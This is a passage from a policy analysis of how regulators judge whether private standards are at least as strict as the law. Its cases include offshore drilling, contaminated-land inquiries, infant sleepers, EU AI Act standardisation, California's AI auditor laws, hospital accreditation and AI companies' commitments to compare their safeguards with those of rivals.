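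RP 75 left offshore companies with more control over their own checks than they had after 2013, when the federal government added requirements that included independent auditors and the right of any worker to stop dangerous work. The legal minimum therefore rose twice, first when regulators made the private standard binding and again when they added to it. The number of blowouts this prevented is hard to estimate because large ones are rare.

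### Inspecting land before a sale

Federal law can make the owner of contaminated land pay to clean it up, even if someone else caused the contamination. Buyers can protect themselves by making "all appropriate inquiries" into the land's history before they buy it. This is a safe harbor, like those in several AI laws. EPA set out the required inquiries in a 2005 rule, and the agency also accepts a private standard, ASTM International's E1527. Both are process-based, because they specify how to look for contamination and set no limit on how much there may be.

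Each time ASTM revises the standard, EPA has to decide whether the new edition still satisfies its rule. In its *Amendment to Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries Under CERCLA* (2013), EPA accepted the 2013 edition but also kept the 2005 edition on its list. Several commenters objected to keeping the older one. EPA agreed that the new edition was better, praised its "additional rigor" and recommended that everyone use it. But it postponed the decision on removing the old edition because it had not proposed to do so.

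EPA's position was awkward but consistent, because two standards can each be at least as stringent as a third and still differ from each other. EPA had asked only whether each edition met its rule, and a test like that doesn't rank the standards that pass. A company choosing between two accepted AI frameworks would likewise have no ranking from the regulator, and might well pick the cheaper one.

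Part of the dispute was whether the new edition required more than the old one. Solvent from a dry cleaner, for example, can soak into the ground and give off vapor that seeps under the property next door. The 2013 edition explicitly required inspectors to consider such vapor. EPA maintained that its own rule and the 2005 edition had always required this, but some users and commenters said inspectors often overlooked it. On EPA's reading, the new edition was no stricter about vapor. It could still lead to more thorough inspections, because fewer people would misunderstand the requirement.

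A law firm's note to clients, *EPA Amends Its All Appropriate Inquiries Rule*, called the 2013 edition "more stringent", although buyers could get the same legal protection from either edition while EPA accepted both.

EPA's *Amendment to Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2014) removed the 2005 edition of ASTM's standard, effective October 2015. Only one of the five commenters opposed this, arguing that the law did not cover vapor by itself. EPA disagreed, and allowed a year for the change because buyers may rely on inquiries they made up to a year before a purchase. The old edition remained acceptable for almost two years after ASTM replaced it.

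Much the same thing happened with the next edition. EPA first proposed to accept the 2021 edition alongside the 2013 one, and commenters complained that buyers would have to compare bids from inspectors working to different standards. This time EPA could respond at once, and its *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022) accepted the new edition and phased out the old one after a year. EPA also published a comparison of both editions with its rule, and found "no legally significant differences" between the rule and the 2021 edition.

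Another commenter objected that the 2021 edition mentioned emerging contaminants, which the rule did not cover. EPA replied that extra elements in an industry standard were no reason to reject it. This reasoning matches the formal definition of stringency.

Judging by their texts, the successive editions that EPA accepted raised the level of care in steps. EPA did not measure whether buyers found more contamination under the newer editions, but its own rule gave it a fixed basis for comparison. Buyers who disliked the private standard could follow that rule instead. In 2013, EPA also warned that it might write the improvements into the rule if inspectors did not adopt them widely.

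### Products for infants

Section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to consider stringency when it adopts voluntary standards for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs, strollers and high chairs. For each product, CPSC must assess the voluntary standard and then issue a rule that is either "substantially the same as" that standard or "more stringent". It must issue the more stringent rule if it determines that doing so would further reduce the risk of injury.

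The voluntary standard is therefore a minimum. In the gas heater case, by contrast, an adequate private standard had legally prevented CPSC from imposing a ban.

CPSC has issued rules for more than 20 kinds of product under section 104. Many adopt the voluntary standard with few changes, but CPSC may have influenced that standard already. Its staff take part in the private committees, and a committee may tighten its standard while a federal rule is on the way. For example, the voluntary crib standard eliminated the traditional side that slides down, which had trapped and suffocated babies, before CPSC's 2010 rule made that change mandatory.

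The rule on infant sleep products went much further than the private standard. ASTM had a standard for sleepers whose surface slopes 10 to 30 degrees, and in 2017 CPSC proposed to adopt it almost unchanged. Two years later the toy company Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million inclined sleepers after more than 30 babies died in them, and CPSC commissioned tests of how babies move and breathe on a slope. The researchers found that a slope can make it easier for babies to roll over and more tiring for them to move out of a position in which they can't breathe.

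CPSC's 2021 final rule limits a sleeper's slope to 10 degrees. A sleeper with a slope of 20 degrees could meet the voluntary standard but not the federal rule. The two can be ranked on slope as simply as two emission limits, and CPSC also had evidence connecting the angle to the harm. Congress banned inclined sleepers separately in 2022.

The rule also covers flat sleep products that no earlier federal standard had covered, and requires them to meet the bassinet standard. A company that sold cardboard baby boxes challenged this part, arguing that CPSC could not regulate products that had no voluntary standard. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 2022. CPSC could therefore go beyond a voluntary standard by covering more products as well as by tightening a limit.

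This is the clearest case of adoption raising protection, but the statute alone did not produce the result. The same test was in force in 2017, when CPSC was ready to accept slopes of up to 30 degrees. CPSC changed its position because of the deaths and the research that followed them.

### What the successful adoptions had in common

EPA compared the private standard with its own rule, and CPSC compared it with evidence about injuries. Both could also revise their decisions without starting over. OSHA had a legal test for choosing the more protective standard in 1971, but it adopted the package of standards too quickly to apply the test properly and then found its exposure limits very hard to change.

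It probably helps if the private body is independent, but it seems to matter more that the agency is able and willing to go beyond the private text. The fire protection association had a better reputation than a trade association, but its grain elevator standard largely missed the main hazard. Manufacturers were well represented on the gas heater committee, yet its standard was reasonable once CPSC had set a deadline for the sensor.

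EPA and CPSC may also have succeeded because their tasks were easier. Each dealt with one subject at a time, and CPSC could measure a slope and count injuries. OSHA had to deal with thousands of provisions at once, and offshore regulators were trying to prevent rare disasters. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a careful comparison from that of an easy subject.

Colorado's repealed AI Act accepted NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 without a comparison, as OSHA had done with private standards in 1971. A legislature could instead follow EPA's method by writing its own list of duties, having an agency check each edition of an outside framework against it, and publishing the comparison. As with the older legal tests, this would work better for notices and incident reports than for internal risk programs. With those programs, the agency would be more like the offshore regulators,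 who could require a management program but had no measure of how much safer it made a well.

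## The dispute over private bodies writing public rules

American law favors private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. These bodies are private organizations in which committees of manufacturers, users and others agree on a text. An agency that writes its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. OMB's Circular A-119, which details the policy, lists lower cost to the government as one reason for it. *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws "Incorporated By Reference" is Fair Use* (Gesmer and Updegrove, 2023) states that in most other countries, government agencies or quasi-public bodies develop standards from the top down.

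### Who writes the standards

Robert Hamilton, a law professor, studied the American practice in 1978 for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. He argued that industry supplies most of the experts because companies employ the people who know a product best and can pay for their time and travel, which consumer groups rarely can. A committee that works by consensus also tends to set a level of strictness that most participating companies can accept.

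The recommendation that followed, ACUS's *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation* (1978), noted that private standards had "gained wide acceptance and a high degree of observance" although nobody could enforce them. Wide observance is an advantage, since a mild standard that companies follow can protect people better than a strict one they ignore. But companies may also follow a standard because it requires little of them.

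The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli made a broader argument in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), based partly on surveys of American and European companies. They see international bodies such as ISO as places where companies compete, because a standard that suits one company's methods forces its rivals to change theirs. Besides technical skill, a company needs early news of a proposal and a national standards body that can represent it effectively. European companies usually have both, while American companies deal with many competing standards organizations at home.

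On this account, industry influence can weaken a standard or make it stricter. A large AI developer that already pays for outside audits might want a standard to require them, because a small competitor would struggle to afford them. A company would still have chosen the level of strictness for its own reasons.

Defenders point to procedural safeguards. Under Circular A-119, a consensus body should be open, balance the interests on its committees, follow due process, hear appeals, and seek general agreement, though not unanimity. For safety standards, ANSI's usual requirement for balance is that no single interest holds more than a third of the seats. A committee of ten manufacturers, ten business customers and ten others would meet this requirement even though companies hold 20 of the 30 seats. The limit stops manufacturers from outvoting everyone else, but they may still be the only members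 who know what a new test would cost.

An agency that wrote the rule itself would need much of the same expertise and would probably ask the same companies for it. The evidence is also mixed on whether private bodies work faster, as their defenders claim. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2024) reports that in the 1970s NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, estimated that a computing standard took an average of three years to develop internally and five with an outside industry group such as ANSI. For grain elevators, however, the private standard came decades before OSHA's rule.

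### What it costs to read them

A private body usually keeps selling its standard after an agency has incorporated it by reference. Nina Mendelson (2014), in *Private Control over Access to the Law*, put the number of such references in the Code of Federal Regulations at nearly 9,500. She argues that the people a rule protects need to read it as much as the companies it binds. A company can treat the price as a business expense, but someone who lives beside a gas pipeline has to buy the document to find out whether the safety agency has accepted a lax standard.

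Peter Strauss, another law professor, was among those who petitioned the Office of the Federal Register in 2012 to require free access. The office refused, but since 2014 it has required agencies to explain how they made the material reasonably available. In *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (2013), Strauss favored a different solution: an agency states the duty in its own rule and treats the private standard as one way to meet it. Everyone could then read the law without paying. This works well if the duty is specific, but if the rule only requires risk to be "acceptable", most of what a reader wants to know is still in the standard.

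Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for drafting. Without that income they would depend more on membership fees, which come largely from companies, so free access could strengthen the industry influence that Hamilton worried about. In *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (2013), Emily Bremer defends a negotiated approach that keeps the copyright and widens access. She also wrote the study behind ACUS Recommendation 2011-5, which urged agencies to work with copyright owners to make incorporated standards available, for example as free read-only copies online. Many American bodies now offer such copies, which would meet most of the pipeline neighbor's needs. However, comparing two long standards requirement by requirement is tedious if the reader can't search, copy or print them.

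The main American court case began in 2013, when ASTM International and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had posted their standards online. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the trial judge eventually reviewed the works one by one and ruled that posting a standard was fair use (lawful use of copyrighted material without permission) if a law had incorporated it, and infringement if not. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit agreed that noncommercial posting of incorporated standards is fair use. The standards bodies had produced little evidence that the free copies hurt their sales.

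The D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright once a law incorporates it. The ruling also didn't require anyone to publish a standard, so free access still depends on somebody choosing to post it. In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania extended similar protection to a for-profit company, UpCodes, by refusing at a preliminary stage to stop it from posting ASTM standards that building codes incorporate. Standards bodies have supported the Pro Codes Act, a bill that would confirm their copyright in incorporated standards if they posted free copies. In 2024 the bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds it needed under an expedited procedure, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

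In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission must disclose four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, that Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had sued to obtain. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. An American agency, by contrast, could leave it to volunteers to post such a text.

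The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the EU's Official Journal cites it, so drafts, agendas and minutes are not covered. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman agrees that the court did not rule on minutes or lists of participants, but treats whether the judgment covers them as an open question.

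### Fundamental rights in a technical committee

A committee setting a standard for gas heaters has to decide how much carbon monoxide is tolerable, which is partly a judgment about how much safety is worth. AI standards raise harder questions of this kind. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring tool wrongly rejects women than men, but they can't determine by measurement how large a difference the law should tolerate.

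Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), while the Act was still a proposal. Its requirements were broad, and a company that followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to meet them. Much of the real rule-making would therefore happen in standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights, and the European Parliament would have no veto over the result. The European consumer organisation BEUC agrees, and its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for legislators to keep the definition of values and fundamental rights out of standards, and to write laws specific enough to leave standards bodies little discretion.

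The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, also accepts that writing AI standards is more than a technical task. Her notice of the 2025 inquiry, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, describes "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights.

CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, make these choices. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission sent the committee a formal request in 2023 and revised it in 2025. After a request, experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft. Anyone can comment on it during a public enquiry, and then the national bodies vote. If the standard passes, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in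 the Official Journal. Only a citation gives companies the presumption of compliance.

Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the Act to the experts but don't draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

For the final review, the European Commission plans to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A standard that passed all these checks would be much easier to rank than ISO/IEC 42001. But some of the Act's duties, such as having a quality management system, concern the company itself, and a standard for those duties can hardly avoid describing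 an organization.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The European Commission has no official statistics on the committee's members. The membership list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, identified 143 members in *Bias Baked In* and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. Two months later, the committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the answers showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

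The two results could both be accurate. Suppose that of 100 experts, 38 work for companies, 17 are consultants and 45 come from elsewhere. Counting the consultants as industry gives industry a 55% majority. If the consultants describe themselves as independent, 62% of the experts are outside industry. Outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. A consultant's clients would matter more than the label, and one request in the complaint to the Ombudsman was that the Commission make consultants disclose their clients.

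Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the inclusiveness group. The EU helps fund this work with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to ETUC, which cover all their standards work, including AI.

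ETUC is dissatisfied with its position. In its slides for a January event that CEN and CENELEC (2026) held for committee officers, it said that only "professional" standardizers could afford to take part. The national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC doesn't have the 34 experts it would need to place one in each country. It has a right to give an opinion on a standard, but it described that right as having "limited teeth".

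The European Commission answers that companies have the technical knowledge needed to write these standards and are also their main users. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against that rule, but not against publishing who the experts work for.

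The Commission's other answer is that public authorities keep control of the result. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and after a citation, member states or the Parliament can object that the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Parliament therefore has more power than Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's criticism might suggest, but it still has no veto. An objection is also hard to win if the law is vague. Article 9 of the AI Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", so it would be difficult to prove that a committee had accepted too much.

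The committee's papers are confidential because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. Their code of conduct also generally forbids participants to reveal who said what. The Commission argues that disclosing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. ETUC's newsletter on inclusiveness is meant to inform outsiders, but it has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of unfinished projects.

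The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the finished standards in a meaningful way. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

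### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC have been slow to finish the main AI Act standards. In October 2025 they announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The measures also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern is understandable, because defenders rely largely on the long process to answer the charge that industry dominates.

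The delay also led to a change in the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, which gives the committee more time. Its recitals list the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

One standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, is finished. It was approved in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. In October it became the first to be cited in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. Providers can rely on it once the high-risk duties apply. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed from the beginning.

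Most of the work is unfinished. An information sheet on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité website lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and reports and 35 in development. Several of the published ones are background reports on subjects such as data quality and environmental sustainability. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It may matter most for stringency, because it is the one that could give more detail than Article 9 on when the remaining risk is acceptable.

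EN 18286 also shows how access changes over a standard's life. In March 2026 the German standards body, DIN (2026), was selling the draft from €149.80. Since the standard was cited in October, the Commission has had to disclose the final text, by its own reading of the 2024 judgment. The public therefore gained the right to a free copy only after the committee had settled the content, although national bodies may let people read a draft for free while it is open for comment.

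### NIST and ISO

American laws on AI often mention NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, but the objections to private standard-setting apply to them differently.

| | NIST | ISO | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Federal agency with no regulatory powers | Private organization of national standards bodies | Private organizations of national standards bodies |
| Reading the final text | Free | Usually paid | Usually paid; the Commission must disclose standards cited in the Official Journal |
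| Following the drafting | Public drafts and comments | Mostly limited to participants | Mostly limited to participants, with a public enquiry |

Under Colorado's repealed AI Act, a lender could have relied on both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in its defense. A rejected loan applicant could have downloaded NIST's framework for free but would have had to buy the ISO standard. NIST also answers to elected officials, which makes it more accountable than ISO but also more exposed to politics. For example, the White House asked it to remove references to diversity and climate change.

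A free text from a public agency can still be hard to rank. Choi argues that NIST's software frameworks are not standards in the usual sense, because they allow a broad range of practices instead of making practice uniform. NIST once tried to write firmer standards. In the first decade after a 1965 law required it to develop federal computing standards, it spent nearly four fifths of its budget for this work on that effort but published only 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and geographic codes. It did better with encryption, where the task was narrow. Choi concludes that NIST's retreat to open-ended frameworks is evidence against uniform rules for software, and that legislators who cite NIST as a standard of reasonable care are in effect accepting self-governance.

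In 2018, Ohio gave companies a defense against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs reasonably conformed to a recognized framework such as NIST's. Anyone can read NIST's framework, but two very different security programs could both conform to it.

### What an outsider can check

A company that claims its framework is stricter than the law's may be relying on a document that costs money to read. A rejected applicant or a journalist who hasn't paid for it would have to trust the company's summary or a consultant's comparison of the two. Free access solves this part of the problem, at least where the frameworks' requirements are specific enough to compare.

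A reader can't tell from a standard's text alone why the committee chose a particular limit. Suppose a future European standard allowed a hiring tool's error rates for men and women to differ by up to two percentage points. That would be stricter than a standard that allowed three. But the committee might have chosen two because research showed that larger gaps did serious harm, or because its members' products already met that figure. In the second case, the stricter limit would change almost nothing in practice. The committee's minutes might show the reason, but an official comparing the two standards would normally have no right to read them.

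## Who decides that one framework is at least as strict as another

When an official compares two standards, other people usually judge them too, and they see different evidence and answer to different critics. Under Colorado's repealed AI Act, a lender and its lawyers would first have chosen a framework. The attorney general could then have disputed the choice, and a judge could have settled the dispute.

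| Decider | What triggers the decision | Main evidence | Who can challenge it | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature that names frameworks | A vote on a bill | Hearings, staff analysis and lobbying | Voters, or a court on constitutional grounds | Nobody compares the texts, and the list goes out of date |
| Attorney general or agency | A statutory duty, a request or the official's own initiative | The two texts and any public comments | Mostly companies, in court | The official never acts, or accepts a weak framework |
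| Court | A lawsuit | Expert witnesses and the company's internal records | The losing side, on appeal | The ruling comes after the harm and covers one case |
| The company itself | A need to comply | Its own analysis or a consultant's crosswalk | Nobody, until a regulator or plaintiff objects | It picks the cheapest framework it can defend |
| European Commission | A finished standard | The standard, the law and the Commission's request | Member states and the European Parliament | Delay, and vague duties to check against |
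| Private verifier under state supervision | A company hires it | Access to the company | The supervising agency, or a court in a later lawsuit | Leniency toward paying clients |
| Rival company | A clause in its own framework | Mostly public documents | Almost nobody | Guesswork that suits the company |

### Legislators, officials, judges and companies

Companies get the most certainty when a legislature names the frameworks, because they never have to prove that those frameworks are strict enough. But legislators don't have to compare the frameworks with anything before they vote. Colorado's Act named two that lacked several of the duties the Act itself imposes. A court can't strike down a statute merely because it relies on a weak framework, so a bad choice can last until the legislature changes the law.

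An agency can correct a mistake faster than a legislature can. California and New York designate federal documents by regulation, which normally gives the public a chance to comment, while Illinois requires only a notice on a website. Most of the pressure on an agency is likely to come from companies, because they know which frameworks they already follow and want accepted. The people a weak framework would harm usually don't know in advance that it will harm them.

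Colorado also gave its attorney general a reason to designate few frameworks. Only the attorney general could sue under the Act, so each designation would have given future defendants an argument against the attorney general's own office.

A judge often has the best evidence, because each side can demand the other's records and cross-examine its experts. But most lawsuits settle before a judge compares frameworks. When a judge does compare them, the harm has already happened, which may make the company's framework look weaker than it did when the company chose it. Two courts may also disagree about the same framework.

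The company usually decides first, and often nobody reviews its decision. Imagine that a laxer framework would save a lender $300,000 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone will contest the choice in court, and a 50% chance that the court would then reject the framework, at a cost to the lender of $20 million. The expected loss is

0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000,000 = $200,000

so the lender gains on average by choosing the laxer framework, even though it thinks the framework is as likely as not to fail the test. A lender that fears bad publicity or a single large loss might still choose the stricter one.

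The European Commission spares companies this risk by deciding in advance whether each harmonised standard meets the law's requirements. It doesn't have to rank the standard against alternatives such as ISO/IEC 42001. Member states and the Parliament have a procedure for objecting, but companies and citizens have no equivalent. The main failure so far has been delay.

### Regulatory markets

Governments often lack the staff and knowledge to judge AI companies' safety practices. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose having private regulators do this work. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license regulators that could achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check compliance. The regulators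 would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government could revoke the license of any that did not achieve the required results.

Under this plan, nobody would need to rank the private regulators' rulebooks. One regulator might require monthly tests and another constant monitoring, and both could keep their licenses if their clients' systems did no more harm than the government allowed. The government would need to be able to measure that harm, however. It might be able to do so for wrongful loan rejections, but catastrophes from frontier models are too rare to count.

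Companies might also shop for the most lenient regulator. If two regulators charge the same fee, but one fails 10% of the systems it inspects and the other 2%, a company that only wants to pass will choose the second. The stricter regulator then has to relax its standards or lose clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's control of licenses to prevent this, but that control works only if the government notices the leniency.

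How the government pays the regulators may matter too. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modeled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behavior, because companies would learn to adjust their behavior to the regulators' effort, leaving regulators little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior they should have caught. The government would still need its own way to find out what the regulators had missed.

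### California's verification laws

California considered something close to a regulatory market and then enacted a much weaker law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

The legal value of a private certificate shrank as SB 813 went through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions. An early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time, based on their plans for ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk". If a system certified by one of these bodies injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had an affirmative defense. A later version replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption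 of reasonable care, and the final law contains neither.

Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its application requirements, its selection criteria and its procedures for suspending or removing an organization. It must consider whether an applicant:

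- can assess a system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- has enough technical expertise on its staff;
- manages its conflicts of interest; and
- is independent of the company it assesses.

A verifier can accept market-rate fees from the company, but the fees can't depend on the result. A company could still choose a lenient verifier, and that verifier could expect repeat business. Applicants for verifier status also propose their own benchmarks and methods, and SB 813 doesn't require the agency to standardize these, so two verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same system.

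No company has to hire a verifier. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can consider the audit and still find the company careless. An audit that revealed a problem the company then ignored might help the person suing. The clause refers to the standard and doesn't mention verification organizations, so an audit by someone without a state designation might be just as relevant.

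Under SB 813, verifiers don't have to decide whether one framework is as strict as another, and passing an assessment doesn't replace any legal duty. The agency has to make a small comparison, because where practicable it should accept reports that an organization prepared for "substantially similar requirements", but only if they also satisfy California's requirements. The second condition matters more, because a report that satisfies California's requirements would presumably be acceptable anyway.

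AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must disclose the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, but they don't have to pass an examination. Auditors can't review their own work, or assign anyone who had a major role in the matter as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months. They can't seek a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

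Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. But the auditor only has to give its report to the company, so outsiders may never see the evidence they would need for a complaint. The agency will also need staff. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

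AB 1405 also contains an equivalence decision, made by the legislature itself. Licensed accountants count as meeting the bill's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. No AI auditor outside the accounting profession can ask for the same treatment.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before the signing. It welcomed amendments that had removed a planned state commission and the state's task of writing safety standards, but argued that California was creating official verifiers before deciding which AI systems needed verification or what an audit should examine. It also objected that the bill did not require applicants to have experience, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods,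 so a state designation could make a weak verifier look credible.

The objection is strong because the law lists what the agency must consider but lets the agency decide the minimum qualifications. The agency could still set high standards. California may also learn what a good audit looks like by supervising auditors before it makes audits compulsory.

The Business Software Alliance's other main concern was that voluntary audits would become expected in practice. It pointed out that SB 813 does not specify who formally identifies a standard, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the system that caused harm. It wanted the legislature to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish fault. The enacted law's protection is narrower than that. It rules out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard, so a plaintiff could still argue that a careful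 company would have hired an auditor.

It instead favors having companies run risk management programs, for instance with NIST's framework, and carry out impact assessments. These would be less burdensome, but a company can do both without an outsider checking the results.

### What hospital inspectors found

Private verification can fail even when the verifier's written standards are strict enough. To receive payments from Medicare, the American health insurance program mainly for older people, a hospital must meet federal conditions on matters such as infection control and fire safety. State inspectors can check that it does, or the hospital can hire a private accreditor whose standards meet or exceed Medicare's. The federal agency that runs Medicare decides whether an accreditor's standards are strict enough, partly by using a crosswalk, a table from the accreditor that matches its standards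 to Medicare's conditions.

The agency also checks the results by having state inspectors visit a sample of the same hospitals soon after a private inspection and look for serious problems that the accreditor missed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, analyzed 500 of these visits from 2000 to 2002 in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, had accredited all the hospitals. State inspectors found that 157 of them fell short of Medicare requirements, and the Joint Commission had not identified any deficiencies at 123 of those.

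The Medicare agency's usual measure, the disparity rate, divides the number of hospitals with missed problems by the number of hospitals in the sample. Here it would be 123/500, or about 25%. But the Joint Commission missed the problems at 123 of the 157 hospitals that had them, or 78%. The disparity rate can be low even when inspections are poor, if problems are rare. If only 5% of hospitals had serious problems and the accreditor missed every one, the rate would be 5%. By the mid-2010s the official rate for hospitals was roughly 40%.

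The deficiencies in the 2004 report amounted to only 2% of the requirements that state inspectors had checked, and most concerned the building, including fire safety. Some problems may have appeared between the two visits, and state inspectors make mistakes too. Still, a gap this large suggests that comparing the written standards was not enough, though it doesn't prove that accreditors were lenient on purpose.

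The Government Accountability Office recommended measuring missed problems better and giving the federal government more power over the Joint Commission, whose hospital program had a special legal status until Congress ended it in 2008. In 2024 the Medicare agency proposed further rules that would require accreditors to include Medicare's own conditions in their standards, inspect in much the same way as the states, and limit the paid advice they give to facilities they accredit. Accreditors with poor results would have to publish a plan to improve. Using Medicare's own conditions would largely remove the need to decide whether different wording was equally strict.

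SB 813 requires verifiers to send the state yearly reports on their methods and funding, but it doesn't require state inspectors to repeat a sample of the verifiers' assessments. Without such checks, California would have no disparity rate, meaning how often inspectors' findings differ from verifiers', and a lenient verifier could keep its designation for years.

### Companies that judge their rivals

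Some AI companies have also promised to compare their safeguards with those of competitors. An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out three situations, two of which concern models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic leads:** if it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
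- **Competitors are careful:** if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard:** if Anthropic could adopt something similar at comparable cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

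OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without "comparable" ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

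If the companies can't find out what a rival does, OpenAI has no permission to lower its safeguards, while Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors doesn't apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information, and adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

Both companies would have to rank safeguards that may not be comparable. A rival might protect its model better against theft but block fewer harmful requests. Neither policy includes a method for weighing one safeguard against the other.

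The evidence for such a comparison is also thin. When OpenAI judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, it considers any public evidence of what other developers have done. Much of that evidence consists of the companies' own frameworks and reports, and published ratings of frameworks are mostly based on what companies promise. OpenAI would learn more by testing its model and a rival's with the same attacks, but this would reveal little about how well the rival protects its model from theft or how closely it monitors models that only its staff can use.

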